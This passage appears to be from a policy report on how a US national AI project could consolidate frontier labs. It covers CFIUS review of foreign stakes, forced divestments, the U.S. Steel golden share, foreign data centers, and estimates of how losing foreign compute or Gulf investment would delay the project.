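In a merger of this kind, an investor's percentage of the new company is the average of its percentages in the old ones, weighted by their values. If *V₁* and *V₂* are the values of the two labs and *s₁* and *s₂* the investor's shares in them, the new share is:

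**(V₁s₁ + V₂s₂) / (V₁ + V₂)**

If OpenAI were valued at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at its offer price of about $1.1 trillion, SoftBank's 13% of OpenAI would become about 7% of the merged company. MGX, which has shares in both, would end up between its two present percentages. A merger paid for entirely in shares therefore can't push any investor above the highest percentage it already holds in either company, but a later cash buyback could. If the merged company bought back half of its shares, all from Americans, SoftBank's stake would double to about 14%.

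Whether CFIUS can review a stake depends more on the rights attached to it than on its size. SoftBank apparently owns none of Anthropic, so the merger would give it an interest in that business for the first time. If SoftBank got a board seat or access to technical information in the merged company, CFIUS could review that as a new investment. If it got only ordinary shares, CFIUS might have nothing to review. CFIUS could also treat a change in an existing investor's rights as a new investment if the change gave the investor control or one of the three kinds of influence.

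| Step towards consolidation | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|
| The government buys a lab and pays every shareholder in cash | No |
| Two labs merge, and foreign holders get passive shares | Probably not |
| Two labs merge, and a foreign holder gets a board seat or technical access | Yes, in most cases |
| A company under foreign control takes over a lab | Yes |
| A lab contracts to supply the project | Not unless a foreign investor gains an interest or new rights |
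| The government orders an operator to supply compute | No |

Two American companies with large foreign owners have merged before. T-Mobile US, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controlled, agreed to merge with SoftBank's Sprint in April 2018. CFIUS cleared the merger that December, after nearly eight months, and T-Mobile accepted the security agreement that it later broke. Antitrust litigation caused much of the remaining delay before the merger closed in April 2020. The foreign owners had a much stronger position than foreign investors have at any lab, since each controlled one of the merging companies.

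A lab merger could also conflict with existing mitigation agreements, if the labs have any. If one lab had promised to keep its network separate and to store certain data only at approved sites, joining its clusters with another lab's could break that promise. The companies would first have to ask CFIUS to amend the agreement, which it can do if the old condition is no longer needed to address the threat. In 2025, CFIUS made material changes to four agreements and ended 23.

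None of this would obstruct a determined President for long. If CFIUS members disagree about a case, the committee can send it to him, and he can let the deal go ahead. No competitor or foreign government has a right to start a review or veto a clearance. CFIUS is more of an obstacle to labs that merge on their own initiative, because one worried department can delay them for months. They could avoid most of the trouble by giving foreign shareholders cash or passive shares.

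### Reopening old deals and forcing investors out

CFIUS normally can't review a deal again once it has cleared it. The U.S. Code allows exceptions if a party gave false information or left out something material, or if a party seriously broke a mitigation agreement and no other remedy would be adequate. A new opinion about the importance of AI is not an exception, so an administration that decided in 2027 that Gulf investors should not fund the labs could not use section 721 to reopen a stake that CFIUS had properly cleared in 2025.

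If investors never filed a stake with CFIUS, the government can still undo the purchase years later. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese company, to sell Jupiter Systems, a Californian maker of video displays that it had bought in 2020. But the government can do this only if the original investment was of a kind that section 721 covers, which excludes a passive 1% stake, however old.

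In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, an American chip startup that Sam Altman also backed. Prosperity7 had led a $25 million investment in the startup. The case did not need a presidential order, and most forced exits probably don't, because investors prefer to leave without publicity.

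The President can act only if he finds credible evidence that the foreign investor might threaten national security, and that other laws are not enough to deal with the threat. Courts may not review these findings. If the investor refuses to sell, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to order the sale. The government normally pays nothing, because whoever buys the shares pays the investor. A forced sale is therefore much cheaper for the government than a compulsory purchase, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

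Investors have some procedural rights. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four planned wind farms near a Navy training area in Oregon. It filed with CFIUS only after the purchase, and that September President Obama ordered it to sell. Ralls sued, and in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had violated the company's right to due process by not giving it notice of the planned decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to respond. The court did not question the President's judgment about security, and it did not give the wind farms back. The two sides settled in 2015, and Ralls had to sell the wind farms.

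*Ralls v. CFIUS* guarantees an investor a hearing, which probably adds weeks or months to a contested case. SoftBank could presumably rely on the ruling, but state funds such as QIA might not be able to, since their right to due process is less certain.

Large companies can resist a divestment order for longer. In August 2020 President Trump ordered TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell its American business within 90 days. The order concerned ByteDance's 2017 purchase of the app Musical.ly, which the companies had not submitted to CFIUS for review. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and the sale went through only in January 2026, after Congress had passed a separate law requiring it. MGX bought 15% of the new American company. The government evidently accepted an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund as part-owner of a company that holds sensitive user data, so it is less likely to order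 the same fund out of the labs soon.

A merger would give the government another opportunity to remove foreign shareholders. If an investor were due to gain influence in the merged company, CFIUS could insist on passive shares or cash instead, regardless of what it had decided about the investor's earlier stake. The review could slow the merger, but it would be the government's best chance to reduce foreign influence over the merged company.

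### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The government's most unusual CFIUS condition came from Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel. The Japanese company agreed in December 2023 to pay $14.9 billion. CFIUS couldn't agree on the case and sent it to President Biden, who blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025. In April President Trump ordered a new review, and in June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a security agreement. The deal closed on 18 June.

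Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion by 2028 and gave the government a golden share. The President can use this share to stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad, cutting the promised investment or closing certain plants early. The government can also appoint a director. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop sending steel to its Granite City plant in Illinois for processing, but reversed the decision after the Commerce Secretary reportedly warned that the President would use his veto.

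A share in an AI lab like the one in U.S. Steel could let the President veto building new clusters abroad or selling capacity to particular customers. That would give the government much more control than its passive stake in Intel does. But most of the known powers over U.S. Steel let the President block changes, not decide what the company makes or for whom. A national project would have to decide what a lab's computers do and for whom.

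The government was also in a strong bargaining position with Nippon Steel, which wanted to buy all of U.S. Steel and had already been refused once. No foreign investor is trying to buy all of OpenAI or Anthropic. If the conditions on a foreign investment were too onerous, a lab could raise the money from Americans instead. Anthropic has enough cash to do without the investment. OpenAI needs outside money more, so a golden share attached to a large SoftBank investment is at least conceivable.

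### New sites and foreign sites

CFIUS reviews purchases of businesses, and building a new data center doesn't require buying a business. If SoftBank bought an ordinary field in Texas and built on it, CFIUS would usually have no say. The same might be true of a joint venture if the partners contributed only cash and built new sites. A good part of the foreign money in Stargate could therefore fall outside CFIUS review, depending on how Stargate's owners set it up.

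The exemption is narrower than it sounds. Ralls had bought small companies that held land rights, permits and contracts to sell power, not working wind farms, and CFIUS treated those companies as US businesses. A foreign company that buys a half-developed data center project could be in the same position.

Since 2018, CFIUS has also been able to review some purchases and leases of land near ports or sensitive government sites. In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, to sell land in Wyoming where it ran a Bitcoin mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base, and to remove its computers. The foreign owner of an AI campus near a port or sensitive site could receive a similar order.

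The America First policy proposed giving CFIUS more authority over new foreign-built sites, especially in AI. This would need an act of Congress. It would probably not affect SoftBank or the Gulf funds, because the policy targeted adversaries such as China.

Sites abroad are almost entirely outside section 721, which covers US businesses and land in the United States. G42 isn't acquiring an American company by building Stargate UAE, and CFIUS cannot make it hand over the chips or keep the site running.

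A mitigation agreement can still affect what an American lab does abroad. If MGX wanted a board seat at a lab, CFIUS could require the lab to keep its most capable models, and the computers that train them, in the United States. The lab would then have less use for data centers in Abu Dhabi. But the agreement would bind only the lab and MGX, so G42 could rent the unused data center space to another company, within the limits of its export approvals.

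## Would a national project need the compute and the money it cannot command?

A national project could mostly do without foreign compute and money if its aim is to stay ahead of China. At the present rate of growth, losing every American-run data center abroad would set the project back by about a month and a half, and losing Gulf investment might add a few weeks to that. If the aim is to stop spies from stealing models, the project would want to keep its best models off foreign machines anyway. Foreign compute and money matter most if the project is supposed to be the world's only developer of frontier AI, because any left outside it could support a competitor.

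### Turning lost capacity into lost time

About 11% of American-run AI compute is probably abroad, and at most about 20%. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months. The following conversion into time is original arithmetic. If a project loses a share *s* of its compute and capacity doubles every *T* months, the delay in months is:

**T × log₂(1 / (1 − s))**

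A project that loses 11% of its capacity has to grow what remains by about 12% to recover. If capacity doubles every nine months, this takes 1.5 months. Recovering from a 20% loss takes 2.9 months.

The nine-month figure is for chips sold each quarter, and the total number in use has grown faster. According to Epoch AI, the total tripled in 2025 and, by an older estimate, has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At those rates it doubles every seven or eight months, which would make the delay shorter. But growth may slow. Epoch AI found some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, though it was not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

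| Capacity doubles every | Growth per year | Delay after losing 11% | After losing 20% | After losing 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 1.2 months | 2.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 1.5 months | 2.9 months | 6.6 months |
| 12 months | 2× | 2.0 months | 3.9 months | 8.8 months |
| 20 months | 1.5× | 3.4 months | 6.4 months | 14.7 months |

The last column is for a developer that depends heavily on one site. Around 40% of Anthropic's estimated compute is at New Carlisle, Indiana. If that campus were in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati government closed it, Anthropic would be set back more than half a year. There is no sign that any American lab depends this much on a foreign site. In the high case for Stargate UAE, OpenAI would have 12% of its compute there, and losing it would set OpenAI back about 1.7 months.

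The formula assumes that the project keeps losing the same share of each year's new chips. If it lost only the machines already abroad and installed all later chips at home, then after nine months the total would have doubled, the missing machines would be 5.5% of it, and the delay would have fallen to about three weeks.

The formula also assumes that American sites keep opening on schedule. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), estimates that a large US data center typically takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips. The project therefore couldn't build a replacement in six weeks, and would have to take over capacity that was about to open, most of which presumably already has customers.

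The project could also take over existing capacity in the United States. The five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they used 45% and had 11% of that abroad. About 32% of the world's AI compute would then be in the United States and used for other work, and the project could replace its foreign machines by taking about 15% of that compute. Programs written for Nvidia's chips would need changes to run well on Google's or Amazon's.

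For large training runs, the computing capacity of the biggest site matters more than total capacity. The record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the largest site in the world will have roughly 5 million H100e in January 2028, when Stargate UAE is due to reach about 2 million, so losing Stargate UAE would not deprive the project of its best training site.

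### Staying ahead of China

American companies run about eight times as much AI compute as there is in China. This is a lead of three doublings, or 27 months at the current rate of growth. Without the companies' sites abroad, the ratio would be about seven to one and the lead about 26 months.

The loss would be much more serious if Chinese companies could use the sites. If they took over all the American-run compute abroad, the United States would have less than four times as much compute as China, and its lead would fall to about 18 months. For this aim, then, denying China the sites matters far more than keeping them, and US law is much better suited to denying access than to keeping the sites.

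China cannot easily close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

But a two-year lead in compute can come with a much shorter lead in models. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank CNAS, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. Following takes less compute than leading, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. If the lead in models is only four months, a six-week delay would use up more than a third of it. The four-month figure comes from a single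 comparison from early 2025, though, and an outright loss of all foreign sites is unlikely.

### Protecting the models

If a project's leaders worried mainly about espionage, they would give up some foreign compute by choice. Brookings lists theft of models, sabotage and covert access among the risks of foreign sites, particularly those where labs develop new models. Sites that only serve customers are exposed too, since a data center needs a copy of a model to run it.

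The project could keep its newest models at home and run older or smaller ones abroad. Egan proposes a similar division for American policy in general, in which frontier training stays in the United States and its closest allies, and other partner countries host less powerful clusters. The foreign sites would still serve customers, which would free some capacity at home, so the delay would be less than 1.5 months.

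Security would probably slow the project down more than the lost compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. The top two levels are meant to protect models from determined states, and no AI company had reached the third when he wrote. He expects the top levels to require intrusive vetting, limits on foreign staff, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices, and thinks this would hurt recruitment and slow research. Losing a tenth of its researchers this way might hurt a lab more than losing a tenth of its chips.

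### Being the only frontier developer

With all the compute on US soil, the project would have 72% of the world's total. Even if a single developer controlled all the compute outside the United States and China, which is 18% of the total, it would have only a quarter as much.

That would not keep it from the frontier for long. If its compute doubled every nine months, it would have as much after 18 months as the project has today. If it also benefited from more efficient methods at the rate Egan gives, it could match the project's present models after about eight and a half months. With those methods but no new chips, it would need about 16 months. These estimates are generous to the competitor, because the 18% is scattered across dozens of countries and companies that have never worked together. But the project would have to stop them from catching up year after year.

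America's allies would be in the best position to compete with a US project. Belfield notes that they dominate much of the chip supply chain through companies such as the Netherlands' ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC. If the United States excluded them, they could start their own project, drawing on these companies and on British and Canadian researchers. He considers this a distant second choice for them, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection. Even so, the allies could slow an American project by withholding supplies.

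Buying out foreign shareholders could also help finance a competitor. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, for example, was worth $163 billion in November, enough to pay for more than 4 GW of data centers. The US government could stop Nvidia from supplying the chips, but that would mean restricting exports to a company from a close ally.

Seizing foreign data centers would not be enough to make the project the only frontier developer. The project would need lasting control over chip exports, and allied governments would have to accept being shut out or get something in return.

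### Replacing foreign money

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, which it calls "significant, but not critical". Total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. If the Gulf withdrew $50 billion of that and nobody replaced it, companies could build about 5% less capacity and, by the same formula, would fall about three weeks behind. Even losing $100 billion a year would set them back only about six weeks.

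American companies have much more to spend. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, around 2% of US GDP. But these companies are running out of spare cash. In June Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To replace foreign investors, the companies would have to borrow more or cut other spending.

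The federal government could replace the Gulf money if Congress agreed. Fifty billion dollars is less than 1% of the roughly $7 trillion the government spends each year, but a large sum for industrial policy. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $53 billion for the American semiconductor industry over several years.

Individual labs depend on foreign money more than the industry does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and SoftBank invested $30 billion in the company that year. If OpenAI had lost that money, found no other investor and cut its computing budget by the full amount, it would have had about 60% less capacity. Its compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so it would have needed about eight months to catch up. This is an extreme case, since OpenAI also has revenue and other investors, but it suggests SoftBank's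 money matters more to OpenAI than the Gulf's does.

Anthropic is more comfortable financially. It reportedly spent about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments would last more than five years, though its spending is growing so fast that the money will not last nearly that long.

Sources disagree about who would suffer most if Gulf investors pulled out. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026), which cites estimates of $2 trillion in long-term pledges from the Middle East, argues that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are more exposed than OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI saw the danger mainly for the two labs, because both were planning to go public, while the larger companies could rely on cash flow and the bond market. Epoch's argument was stronger in April. Anthropic has since completed its listing, and the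 large companies have less cash to spare, so the difference in exposure is now smaller.

The war with Iran was a partial test of whether growth in AI depends on Gulf money. In April the Strait of Hormuz was still mostly closed, and the pipelines that bypass it carried only a fraction of the 20 million barrels of oil a day that had passed through it before. Gulf funds had less new money to invest, yet sales of AI chips kept growing strongly. The test is weak because it isn't clear how much investment the funds withheld, and Saudi Arabia and the Emirates said in March that they did not plan to change their investment strategies.

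A project that turned down data center sites in the Gulf might also lose investment from the region. Electricity costs more in the UAE than in the United States, so Epoch suggests that American companies plan data centers in the Gulf partly to build relationships with investors there. Losing 11% of compute and 5% of spending together would set the project back by a little over two months.

### Staying on US soil

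The simplest option is to do without foreign compute and accept the delay. This requires no cooperation from foreign governments, and it suits a project that cares about secrecy. Epoch thinks the United States could eventually absorb data centers diverted from other regions, although the country might run short of suitable sites with grid connections.

Problems at home could easily delay the project more than losing its foreign sites would. If local opposition or a lack of power held up all new American capacity by a year, the delay to the project would be about eight times as long as the delay from giving up every site abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that legislators in several states, including Virginia and Georgia, have proposed bills to block new data centers. Companies can save a year or more by generating their own electricity from gas, but large turbines now take two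 to three years to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028.

A government project could build on federal land and give its own orders for transformers and turbines priority over other customers' orders. It would probably gain more from using those powers in Ohio or Texas than from a legal fight over compute in Abu Dhabi.

### Moving chips and work home

Labs could move their work to the United States much faster than they could move their hardware, because copying a model takes less than an hour. But the work would then need available machines there, so moving it doesn't add any compute.

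If the owner and the host state agreed, the project could ship the computing equipment out of a data center abroad and leave the building behind. The chips are the most valuable part of a data center, and Bank of America estimates that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the cost, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Installation need not take long. CoreWeave needed about three months to get new hardware running in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

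The equipment would need a building in the United States with enough power and cooling, and such buildings are already scarce. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is power, not a surplus of chips. A company with an empty data hall would usually prefer to fill it with new chips, which do more work for the same electricity. Bringing old chips home makes sense only if new ones are harder to get than power, for instance after a war or blockade stopped production in Taiwan, or if the purpose is to keep the old chips away from someone else.

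### Turning foreign operators into US companies

If every operator outside China became American, as BIS has already suggested for G42, US companies would run about 90% of the world's AI compute instead of 81%. The difference equals about 1.4 months of compute growth, and the project could use the extra capacity only where the host states allowed it.

It would help a project more if that project wanted to be the only frontier developer, because it would remove companies that might work with a competitor. But governments that use local operators to stay out of reach of American law could set up new companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host state can also tax a data center and require cloud companies to work with local partners, regardless of who owns the data center or the cloud companies.

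The option is most promising for the few large companies that are still waiting for American chips.

### Agreeing terms with host states

Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier AI in a public-private partnership with its allies and the leading companies. He models it on the program that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allied countries shared the costs and got different levels of access depending on what they paid. His proposed partners include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and EU countries, but not the Gulf states.

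He compares the allied project with a private project and a purely national one on seven points. He thinks the allied project would be the most legitimate, the safest, the least likely to provoke rivals or start a conflict, and the hardest for one government to misuse, but that a national project would be more secure and a private one more feasible. He also thinks full nationalization is very unlikely, because the companies would cost trillions of dollars to buy and would fight a seizure in court.

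The allied project would still put its main clusters in the United States, under American security. Spreading a training run across several countries would make it slower and harder to protect. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took about twice as long to train this way. The US government would probably make the final decisions, while allies could object or leave. The partnership would bring in allied money, chips and researchers but give the project little control over existing data centers abroad.

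His argument about costs has weakened since 2024. He thought a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars might be too much for a single company, but American companies together now spend more than that every year. The political argument has held up better, because an allied project would give the countries that supply the chips a reason not to start their own projects. But those countries might doubt America's promises. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

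Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a looser arrangement they call a compute coalition. Democracies would speed up approval of one another's data centers, cooperate on supply chains and agree on security standards, without a central organization or a joint project. The authors argue that the United States can't build all the AI infrastructure the world needs, because its grid is too limited, political opposition is growing, and some foreign customers need computing near them. Allies could contribute Canadian hydropower, Australian sunshine and European capital.

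A coalition of this kind would add capacity slowly in some countries. A large data center takes an estimated 34 months to build in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States and 22 in the Emirates before the war. The coalition would also give the United States no right to command its members' data centers. Governments that joined to get more say over AI would be unlikely to welcome an American order to hand them over, so consolidation by force could break up the coalition.

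### Who would depend on whom?

Brookings warns that host states could gain leverage over the United States, and compares the danger to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. It adds that Washington might have to make new commitments to defend the sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues believe that a country could do real harm by taking even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute offline. They also caution against relying too much on the Gulf, which has close ties to China and produces less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States.

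Egan, by contrast, supports building in the Gulf, provided the United States keeps its lead in frontier compute. She argues that if Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates run American chips, cloud services and models, they have less reason to buy from China and more reason to maintain close ties with the United States, which also gains influence over how they use AI. She recommends continuing the Gulf partnerships, with safeguards that prevent either country from overtaking the United States.

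Both arguments can be right at different scales. At the nine-month doubling rate, a host or group of hosts would need to hold about 37% of a project's compute for its loss to set the project back by six months. Epoch doubts that the whole Gulf was ever going to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers. At that scale, the hosts probably depend on American technology more than the project would depend on them, because local copies of a model soon fall behind without updates from the lab.

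A sudden closure would hurt more than the average suggests, because customers would lose service at once and compute is already scarce enough that rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. A host state's agreement to give several months' notice might therefore be more useful to the project than a guarantee of permanent access. Notice would give new American capacity time to open, and a host would find it easier to promise because it would keep the right to refuse access.
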